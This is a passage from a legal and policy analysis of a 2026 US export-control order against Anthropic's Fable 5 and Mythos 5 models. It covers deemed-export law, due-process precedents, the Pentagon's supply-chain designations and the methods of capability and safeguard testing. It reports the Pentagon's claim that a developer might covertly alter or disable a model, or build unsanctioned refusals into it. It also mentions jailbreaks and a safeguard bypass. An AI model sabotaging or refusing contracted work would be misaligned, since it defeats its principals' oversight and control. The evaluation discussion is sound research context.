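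To apply the order to ordinary customers without relying on particular outputs, the government has to argue that remote access is itself an export. For foreigners inside the United States, the deemed-export rule requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that a release must reveal the technology, and that potential access is not enough. Using Fable 5 does not reveal its weights, design or code.

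BIS's earlier opinions are the main obstacle to justifying the order for users abroad. The law firm Wiley traced them in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). In 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power through the cloud is not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. In several other opinions it found that a company does not export software by letting foreigners use it on an American server, as long as they cannot download it and do not receive code, a licence key or controlled technology. Fable 5 was a service of almost exactly this kind. The only real doubt is whether some of its replies contained controlled technology, which returns to the earlier argument about outputs.

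Commerce could answer that AI models differ from older software because of distillation, which means sending a model a huge number of questions and using the answers to train another model. Anthropic itself has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. If enough replies let a competitor rebuild much of what a model can do, remote access transfers the technology a little at a time.

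Harvard Law Review's response draws on how the regulations treat ordinary programs. Programmers write readable source code, but computers run object code, which people mostly cannot read. A skilled engineer can work back from object code to source code, though the process is slow and difficult. BIS still leaves object code out of its definition of a deemed export, so it has accepted some risk that foreigners in the United States will extract technology from programs they are allowed to use.

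The comparison with reverse engineering is imperfect, since distillation copies a model's behaviour without recovering its weights and may work at a scale that reverse engineering rarely does. But distillation takes a very large number of prompts, so the danger it poses would support limits on bulk use, or on particular laboratories, much better than it would support a ban on a foreign employee asking one question.

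Anthropic had another possible defence, because the regulations do not cover software that its owner has already published. Fable 5 had been on general sale for three days. But Anthropic had published a service and kept the software to itself, so this defence is hard to reconcile with the claim that users never receive the model. A lawyer could still combine the two by arguing that if letting a customer prompt Fable 5 amounts to releasing it, then Anthropic had released it to the whole world on 9 June. That argument would not help with Mythos 5, which only a few partners could use.

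The government has explicit powers over some online services under a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate transactions as well as exports. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which rest on that act, already cover certain cloud-based services. Harvard Law Review doubted that Commerce could apply the Treasury's interpretation to a statute about exports. It thought the emergency powers act would have been an even weaker basis for the Anthropic order, partly because the act forbids controls on "informational materials".

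### The Remote Access Security Act

Five months before the order, the House voted to give Commerce the power that the department would claim in June. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill would add remote access to the activities that Commerce can control under the 2018 Act. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

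The sponsors mainly worried about Chinese companies renting time on advanced chips they cannot legally buy. But in the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), Representative Michael Baumgartner also gave the example of foreigners gaining access to tools for offensive cyber operations, which resembles the later complaint about Fable 5.

The bill's author, Representative Mike Lawler, told the House that under current law, physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". If Lawler was right, Commerce lacked the power it used against Anthropic's ordinary customers. Representative Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said only that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access, which leaves open the possibility that Commerce already had the power by implication.

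A vote in one chamber does not change the law, and what members believed in 2026 is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018. But the members who work on export controls saw a gap, and that still counts against the government because BIS's own opinions had described the same gap for years.

The bill to close this gap was still before the Senate Banking Committee in August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act*. A companion bill that Senator David McCormick introduced in December 2025 went to the same committee. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, two House members introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported that the sponsors still described remote access to chips as a loophole.

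In November the Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with part of the problem by regulation. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to get a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will supply large amounts of computing power to firms headquartered in China or certain other countries. An existing centre also needs a licence if it starts supplying such firms.

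BIS thus reached remote users by controlling what happens to the chips, without declaring that using a computer from abroad is an export. The agency may have had practical reasons, since a few data centres are easier to police than millions of users. But one would also expect this approach from an agency unsure of its power over remote use. Wiley's lawyers concluded that the rule narrows the old position on cloud services without overturning it.

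The November rule does not clarify the position of companies that sell access to models. It also formally removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The published regulations therefore contain less about AI models now than when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

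One of Anthropic's customers did take the question to court. Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose, sells lawyers drafting and case-management software that runs on Anthropic's models. Its development team includes Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June it sued the federal government in Washington, in *Legion Legaltech v. United States*. It called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

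Legion asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek a preliminary injunction to block enforcement during the case. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), Legion argued that the government had gone beyond what was allowed by the 2018 Act, the emergency powers law and the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies act.

Legion's strongest argument was that using a model over the internet is not a release of the model. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its replies are "informational materials", but this argument was weaker because the protection for such materials is in the emergency powers law, and Lutnick had relied on the 2018 Act.

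Legion dropped the suit once Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, a lawyer at the firm, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The court never ruled on that question, and even a plaintiff who continued the suit would have faced limits on how far judges can review export controls.

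Anthropic was not a party to the case. When reporters asked about it, the company pointed to a statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter. Anthropic was then negotiating with the department that could let it sell its best products again, so it had little reason to challenge that department's powers in court.

### What a private letter leaves unclear

Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the order became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Harvard Law Review's analysis, which drew on the published text, found the legal backing "novel and uncertain". The second judgement seems right. Lutnick's order would have had a stronger legal basis if he had limited it to the weights, to replies containing working exploits, or to users linked to the listed countries. Any of these limits would also have let most people keep using Fable 5.

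Commerce has not given up the broader claim. When Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" to export the two models, "including deemed export" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). That wording implies the earlier requirement was valid. In July, Kessler warned that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict models whose developers skip the voluntary testing process in the president's June order, S&P Global reported.

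Other developers cannot tell what would lead BIS to use those tools. Lutnick named two models but set no general test, such as a level of hacking ability or a kind of jailbreak. OpenAI, for example, cannot tell whether GPT-5.5 was spared a similar order because it was less capable, because nobody had reported a jailbreak to the Treasury secretary, or because the company was on better terms with the White House. A Cato Institute commentary argued that if advanced hacking ability was the reason, the administration should also have been sending letters to other laboratories. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had sent any. Because the letters are private, a developer might not learn that a competitor had received one.

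Customers have a similar problem. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find out which of their foreign employees and contractors could access the two models, including through internal tools and automated agents that send prompts without anyone choosing the model. A company can do this once BIS has named a model, but it cannot know which model BIS will name next.

There is a case for secrecy in the chip trade, because advance notice of a rule gives buyers time to stockpile. The case is weaker for a model that people use remotely, because customers cannot stockpile access and the developer can end it within hours. Kessler said at a hearing that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, and that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

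## What do courts require when the government acts on security evidence?

American courts normally expect an agency to give reasons for a decision and to base them on evidence it had at the time. Congress has exempted export controls from most of this review, so a company challenging an order like Lutnick's would have to rely mainly on the Constitution or on the argument that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Cases about other national-security decisions, especially blacklists, are the best guide to how such a challenge would fare. In those cases, judges have often required fair procedure but accepted fairly thin evidence.

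### How courts review an ordinary agency decision

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 lets people harmed by a federal agency's decision ask a court to set it aside. The agency files an administrative record, the material it had when it decided, and the judge checks whether that record and the agency's stated reasons support the result, rather than deciding the matter afresh. The challenger has the burden of persuading the court.

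A court will strike down an agency decision that is "arbitrary and capricious". In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California restated the usual tests in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. A decision is arbitrary and capricious if the agency relied on factors Congress did not want it to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. The agency must also give its real reasons. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census because it did not match how the department had reached its decision.

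When courts review an agency's findings of fact, they look for "substantial evidence". *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* (Garcia, 2026), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), requires only as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept as adequate. An agency can therefore win even if the judges would have reached the opposite conclusion. Substantial evidence is a standard of review, which limits how closely a court checks the agency's work, rather than a standard of proof for the agency itself.

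### The exemption for export controls

Under *50 U.S.C. § 4821*, functions exercised under the 2018 export-control law are exempt from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). The exemption removes the duty to publish a proposed rule and take comments, the rules for formal hearings, and the sections that let courts set aside arbitrary decisions.

Penalties are an exception, because Commerce must offer a hearing on the record before it can fine a company for breaking the export rules. A company that ignored an is-informed letter would therefore get more process before a fine than a company that obeyed the letter and shut down its product. The exemption also does not cover section 552, the Freedom of Information Act, although the export law separately keeps much licensing information confidential.

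Congress wrote a similar exemption into the Export Administration Act of 1979. In *United States v. Bozarov* (1992), a federal appeals court upheld that exemption but said judges could still hear claims that the department had violated the Constitution or exceeded the authority Congress gave it.

The excess-of-authority claim is hard to win. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass" and limited it to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific statutory prohibition. Legion LegalTech's best argument, that using a model over the internet is not an export, might have failed this test even if correct, because the 2018 law does not explicitly forbid the government to control remote access.

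A challenger could argue that the exemption does not apply. It covers only functions "under" the export law, so if serving a prompt is not an export, the order may not have been such a function, and the APA would apply. A court might well reject this argument as circular, since any challenger could then escape the exemption by alleging that the department had misread the law.

The export exemption is less likely to bar constitutional claims than claims under the APA, because it mentions only sections of the APA. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a case about a dismissed CIA employee, the Supreme Court required very clear language before it would read a statute as barring constitutional claims.

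### Notice and a chance to answer

*Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (D.C. Circuit, 2014) is the leading case on what due process adds. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought four small companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon, near airspace the US Navy used for training. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that reviews foreign purchases for security risks, ordered Ralls to stop building. President Obama then ordered it to sell the four companies, and Ralls never saw the evidence against it.

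The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the D.C. Circuit held that it could still review whether the procedure had been fair, and found that it had not. Ralls had a right to be told of the action, to see the unclassified evidence behind it, and to try to rebut that evidence. The court did not give Ralls any classified material or decide whether the wind farms were dangerous. An AI company could use *Ralls* to challenge an export order because Congress has also tried to keep courts from reviewing those orders.

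The same court extended the rule in August 2026, in a case about the Pentagon's decision to put Hesai on its list of "Chinese military companies". Hesai makes lidar sensors, which use light to help cars measure distances. The Pentagon listed the company in January 2024, withdrew the listing that October, and immediately relisted it on partly new evidence.

In July 2025 a district judge upheld the Pentagon's listing of Hesai as a Chinese military company. The evidence included an article suggesting a link between Hesai and a company founded to supply electronics to the Chinese military, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025). The Pentagon had added the article to the record only after Hesai asked the court to rule, and blamed the delay on an administrative error.

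The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling on 18 August 2026 without deciding whether the evidence was good enough. Garcia (2026), in *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, wrote that the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified material and let it respond before making the decision final, because the Constitution required this even though the statute did not expressly do so.

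The Pentagon argued that a warning might help companies hide their ties to China, for example by moving assets into new firms. The court wanted a specific explanation of how this would happen with Hesai, a publicly traded company that had already been on the list for months. The Pentagon also argued that any error was harmless because Hesai had not said what evidence it would have offered. The court refused to assume that a reply would have made no difference, partly because Hesai could not tailor its arguments to evidence it had not seen.

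Hesai gained little in practice. The court left the listing in place while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, and the Pentagon had already listed the company again in June.

A company can claim due process only if the government has taken away something the Constitution protects. Hesai relied on the "stigma-plus" doctrine, which covers damage to a reputation if the government also removes a legal right. The listing harmed Hesai's reputation and made it ineligible for some government contracts. The drone maker DJI had lost a similar claim four days earlier. It had argued only that the stigma shut it out of its trade, but it still led the world market.

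Anthropic would have found this step harder in a case about the June order. The government would surely have cited *Buttfield v. Stranahan* (1904), in which the Supreme Court said that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. Anthropic could have replied that Lutnick had cut off existing contracts, including service to foreigners inside the United States, and that this resembled ordering Ralls to give up property it had already bought. No court seems to have decided whether that argument is enough for an online AI model.

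### How much evidence have courts accepted?

In two cases from 2021, the government's evidence fell short even under the lenient APA test. That January, the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on an earlier list of Chinese military companies, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied mainly on Xiaomi's investment in 5G and artificial intelligence and on a state award for entrepreneurs that its founder had received.

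In *Xiaomi Corp. v. Department of Defense*, Judge Rudolph Contreras noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had won the award and that the technologies were becoming common in consumer products. He read the statute as requiring effective control by the Chinese government or military, and found that neither the award nor the technologies came close to showing it. Contreras blocked Xiaomi's designation in March, and the Pentagon agreed in May to drop the company from the list. That same month, he blocked the designation of Luokung, a mapping company, after finding that the Pentagon had again read the law too broadly and offered too little evidence.

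The evidence against DJI was not obviously stronger. A Chinese planning agency had recognised DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers", and a news article reported that such centres receive subsidies and tax breaks. DJI said the article did not show that the company itself had received any of these benefits, but Garcia found it reasonable for the Pentagon to infer that it had.

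The difference lies largely in the statutes. The test under the newer law is whether a company knowingly receives certain kinds of state assistance, which is much easier to prove than control. When an agency has to prove only a modest claim, even patchy evidence can count as substantial.

The newer law still limits the government to some extent. On 7 August 2026 Chief Judge James Boasberg temporarily blocked the listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese biotechnology company, after finding factual defects in all three of the Pentagon's reasons, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026).

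Lutnick cited a military-intelligence risk as the reason for the June order, but Amazon's finding was not about that risk. If ordinary APA review had applied, his choice of reason might have mattered as much as the strength of the finding. A judge would have looked for evidence of the cited risk in the record as it stood on 12 June, and later tests or promises could not have made up for missing evidence.

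### The Pentagon's two designations of Anthropic

Anthropic has tested some of these rules in court over its earlier dispute with the Pentagon. On 4 March 2026 it received two notices labelling it a supply chain risk. One cited 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which concerns the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other cited 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Anthropic challenged the first notice in a federal district court in California and the second in the D.C. Circuit.

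The Pentagon made its written case in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic over its contract. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought the Pentagon had crossed Anthropic's "redlines" on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He also wrote that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

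Anthropic's executives answered in sworn statements that the company cannot see, change or shut down a model once it is running on Pentagon systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new model before using it. The government offered nothing to contradict this and shifted its argument to the danger that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version before delivery.

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin, who had blocked the government's measures with a preliminary injunction in March, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that the government should have given it notice and a chance to respond. Lin reasoned that notice would have been useful because Michael's main fear rested on a misunderstanding of the technology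 that Anthropic could easily have corrected.

Several other facts in Lin's ruling help explain why she thought the security rationale was a pretext:

- Hegseth announced the designation on 27 February, and Michael's memo supporting it came one business day later.
- The day after the designation became final, Michael emailed Anthropic about their contract talks to say "I think we are very close here".
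- A few days before it, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security.
- The Pentagon's own rules called for a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but Michael wrote the assessment himself.

Lin also held that stubbornness over a contract does not make a supplier a likely saboteur. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier by lawful means. But the orders she struck down went much further, telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and, on their face, barring military contractors from any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on contractors.

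The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the Pentagon from the start. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary in an online archive of civil-rights cases.

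On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk under the statute (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). In his view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered within its contract (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He also rejected Anthropic's constitutional arguments. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

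The two rulings are hard to reconcile completely, but the laws differ. The 2018 statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, so the Pentagon did not have to treat Anthropic as an adversary. The D.C. Circuit also reviewed a narrower measure, a designation concerning the Pentagon's own supply chain, while Lin reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott by government contractors.

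Even so, the judges disagreed about what counts as evidence of a future risk. Lin saw no concrete reason in Anthropic's objections to expect sabotage. Katsas accepted that a company with firm views about how the military should use its model might build those views into the next version. His argument has some force because developers do shape what their models refuse to do. But it could apply to any developer with a usage policy, and it gives little weight to the Pentagon's tests before deployment.

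Both cases remain unresolved. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling. For now, the Pentagon can keep using the 2018 law to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, even though Lin found the parallel designation unlawful.

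### Is blocking a model a restraint on speech?

Lin's free-speech ruling protected what Anthropic's leaders said in public, but it did not decide whether Claude's replies, or the model itself, are speech. That question matters more for an order blocking a model's release, because courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", a government measure that stops expression before it happens.

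The closest precedent is about encryption. In the early 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him that he needed an export licence, as he would for a weapon. Bernstein sued, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him by two votes to one. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, and that the licensing rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion to stop them from doing so.

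The panel also objected that applicants had no firm deadline for a final decision and no meaningful review by a court. Both are defects under *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case about film censorship, which requires a censor to act quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof there. If blocking a model is censorship in this sense, the exemption in § 4821 would weaken the government's case, because it keeps judges from reviewing most export decisions.

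*Bernstein* is famous but has limited value as precedent, because the Ninth Circuit withdrew the panel's opinion later in 1999 when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges. The government then relaxed its encryption rules before the larger panel ruled. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

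For an AI company, the argument is strongest when it is about the model's replies. People use models to learn about politics, medicine and history, and the First Amendment protects the right to receive information as well as to publish it. An order that shuts down Fable 5 to stop it from writing exploits also stops people from using it to learn about these subjects. Developers can add that they choose what a model will and will not say, much as a publisher chooses what to print. The comparison with Snuffle is closer when a developer releases a model's weights for others to study.

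The government would reply that it is regulating what the model does. A working exploit breaks into a computer whether or not anyone reads its code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs, because the ban targeted the program's function. The reasoning in *Bernstein* also applies poorly to model weights, because researchers can study them but nobody reads billions of numbers the way cryptographers read source code. Foreigners abroad generally have no First Amendment rights, but Americans who want to hear from them or speak to them do.

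It is also uncertain whether a model's replies count as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's death, said she was not yet prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

A court would probably be most receptive to the prior-restraint argument if the government blocked a whole model because of the ideas it might express, and least receptive if the government blocked only working attack code or access by a particular hostile group. The June order fell in between because it was prompted by concern about a dangerous function but also cut off ordinary conversation and research.

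### Why judges defer, and where they stop

The most persuasive argument for deference is that judges lack the expertise to tell easily whether a model seriously endangers military networks, and wrongly lifting a restriction could do great harm. When the D.C. Circuit heard Anthropic's case in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, and Rao described AI as a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

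Courts have the most reason to defer to government experts when those experts have assessed the evidence. Lin gave little weight to the Pentagon's claim of special expertise partly because its evidence did not support the suspicion of sabotage. A court reviewing the June order might similarly ask who assessed Fable 5, which Kessler's testimony to Congress left unclear.

The government has good reason to withhold some secret evidence, but courts have found ways to handle cases that involve it. In the precedents Garcia relied on in Hesai's case, the government had to disclose only its unclassified evidence, even when it was designating an organisation as a foreign terrorist group. Judges can also read secret material privately.

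DJI's case shows that a court may have to check the government's secret evidence, even if the company may never see it. The Pentagon had blacked out its whole explanation for finding that DJI contributes to China's defence industry. The district judge upheld the finding from public evidence alone, without reading the unredacted version. The D.C. Circuit ruled that this was a mistake and sent the case back, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026).

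Courts may let the government act before holding a hearing when it needs to move quickly. The Supreme Court once allowed officials to seize a yacht without warning because its owner could have sailed it away, and the D.C. Circuit let the State Department close a foreign mission without a prior hearing. However, Garcia wrote that the government must explain why giving notice would cause harm in the particular case, and that a general appeal to national security is not enough.

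The government could plausibly have argued that it needed to act quickly on Fable 5. Anthropic could not have hidden the model, but an attacker could have used the reported bypass during a week of written arguments. That risk would support a short emergency restriction, though it would not explain why the government could not give Anthropic its reasons and unclassified evidence in the days that followed.

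### The procedural minimum

Where a security decision takes away a protected interest, the due process cases support a fairly modest set of duties:

- Tell the company what action the government plans to take.
- Show it the unclassified evidence.
- Let it answer, at least in writing, before the decision becomes final.
- If the danger is too urgent for that, be able to explain why in this particular case, and give the company a real chance to answer soon afterwards.

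Where the APA also applies, the agency needs genuine reasons and some evidence for each fact the law requires. These APA duties largely do not apply to an export-control order like the one against Anthropic, so the constitutional duties matter most, if the company can show a protected interest.

The minimum does not include an oral hearing, access to classified evidence, a decision-maker from outside the agency, or a showing by the government that the danger is more likely than not. A company that proves a violation may remain under the restriction, as Hesai did, while the agency goes back and follows the proper steps. An AI model may be out of date within months, so this delay could hurt its developer nearly as much as losing the case.

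## What can tests show about a model's dangers and safeguards?

A few clear successes in testing are enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. It is much harder to show that a model lacks an ability, or that nobody will get past its safeguards. Even a reliable score does not show how much danger the model adds.

### How capability tests work

A capability test gives a model a set of tasks and counts how many it completes. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built one such test, ExploitBench, from 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a report on a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), the tested model receives a vulnerable version of the software and the patch that repairs it. It must then build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial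 credit for intermediate steps, such as crashing the program, and full credit for an exploit that can run any code.

The choice of tasks determines what a score means. A model that does well on ExploitBench is good at exploiting flaws that someone else has found, but it may be poor at finding flaws itself.

Tasks can also be too easy. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in its review *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both scored near the maximum on many of the tests people first used to compare them. This hid a gap that harder tests later revealed. Some of the early comparisons also used an older internal version of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5.

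A model may also have seen public test questions during training, so CAISI keeps some of its tests private. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model, the company's own figures showed it performing as well as American models that were about two months old. NIST reported that on CAISI's tests, some of them unpublished, V4 performed only as well as an American model that was about eight months old. Leaked questions may explain part of the difference, although the two sets of tests also covered different tasks.

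Scores also depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting a model's best performance. They can reword the instructions, supply better tools, allow more computing time, or switch off safeguards that cause refusals. When CAISI gave GLM-5.2 maths problems without the answer format that its developer recommends, the model's scores were 5 to 10% lower. An attacker who works on a model for months may get more out of it than an evaluator who has only a week.

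A failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the instructions may have been poor, the time limit too short, or the attempts too few. In July 2026 British and American government testers gave Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, ten attempts at The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. The model completed the whole attack once (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). If its true success rate is 10%, testers who stopped after three attempts would have had a 73% chance of seeing no success.

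Apollo Research's *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (2025), a policy memo from a group that tests models for deception, calls this an open problem in evaluation. It recommends that agencies write down the results they expect before testing a model and compare them with the actual results afterwards. This would stop an agency from deciding what counts as dangerous after seeing the score, but it would not reveal a hidden ability.

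### What 50 tasks can establish

Suppose a model completes 30 of 50 independent tasks, a success rate of 60%. An official wants to know whether it would succeed more than half the time on tasks of this kind. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.136

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a result typically falls from the true rate by chance. Here it is about 7 percentage points, so the margin is about 14 points and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%. That range includes 50%, so the test does not show that the model would succeed more often than not. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would complete 30 or more of the tasks about one time in ten.

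With 60 successes on 100 tasks, the margin of error would fall just below 10 percentage points, and the whole range would lie above 50%. An evaluator needs four times as many tasks to halve the margin. Whether an official may act on the weaker result depends on the standard of proof.

CAISI's results show that the choice of benchmark can change which model officials judge more dangerous. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 capture-the-flag challenges, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% and Mythos Preview 65.6%. Each score has a standard error of just under 3 points, so chance could easily explain the difference. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview led by 57.2% to 40.7%, with standard errors of about 1 point. An official who used only CTF-Archive would have had no good reason to treat Mythos Preview as the more dangerous model.

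The calculation assumes that the tasks are independent. If the 50 tasks were ten variations on each of five flaws, a model that solved one variation of a flaw would probably solve the others, and the test would provide much less information than 50 independent tasks. In February 2026 NIST published a statistical method that estimates how hard each task is and separates the sources of variation in a score. NIST researchers applied it to 22 models and three public tests, and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. But no statistical method can correct for tasks that do not resemble real attacks.

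### Danger compared with what?

To measure uplift, an evaluator has to compare people who use the model with people who use the best alternative already available. Comparing them with people who have no help at all would make almost any useful tool, including a search engine, look dangerous.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The researchers gave 77 participants the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with the companies' filters against dangerous requests switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus, and the staff who judged the results did not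 know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% range from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The range is so wide because few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rate they found in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

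Other measures favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% of participants succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 55.3% in the internet group. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

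The trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. The models may still have given some help, and the trial covers only novices. Many participants made limited use of the models, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The researchers warned against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and developers have since released much more capable models.

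Hong and colleagues asked whether AI models as a whole help novices, and their comparison group suits that question. A government deciding whether to restrict one new model needs a different comparison group, because people who lose access to that model can turn to its competitors. The trial would give one group the new model and the other group the best models that would remain available.

Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview came closer to this comparison. The review appeared on 11 June 2026, the day before the government restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of which measure the ability to build exploits, into an index. It then compared each model with the trend since early 2025.

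Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months. A model's lead over the trend roughly measures its uplift in building exploits and suggests how long that uplift will last. If the trend continues, other new models will catch up with Mythos Preview within about seven months, and restricting it will then achieve little.

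The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In April and May, 21 notable organisations recorded 142% and 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using Anthropic's models, so defenders were searching much harder than before. Older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same spending. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned.

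Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws probably came from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. A fairer test would give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget.

### How evaluators test safeguards

A safeguard test needs a definition of failure, and in cybersecurity that definition is disputed. Under the definition Anthropic set out in July 2026, Fable 5's filters should block clearly harmful work, such as writing ransomware, and also risky work that professionals do legitimately, such as developing exploits. They should let users fix flaws that someone has already identified.

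The filters should also stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find. Finding easier flaws is acceptable in principle, but the filters block a large share of those requests as a safety margin. By this standard, a prompt that gets Fable 5 to find a simple flaw may not have defeated any important protection.

The wording of a request can also change the result. GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests in one CAISI test but refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which asked for exploits without stating a criminal purpose. CAISI also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, and found that the most effective public jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers to malicious hacking requests less detailed. Getting past a refusal therefore does not always give an attacker useful help.

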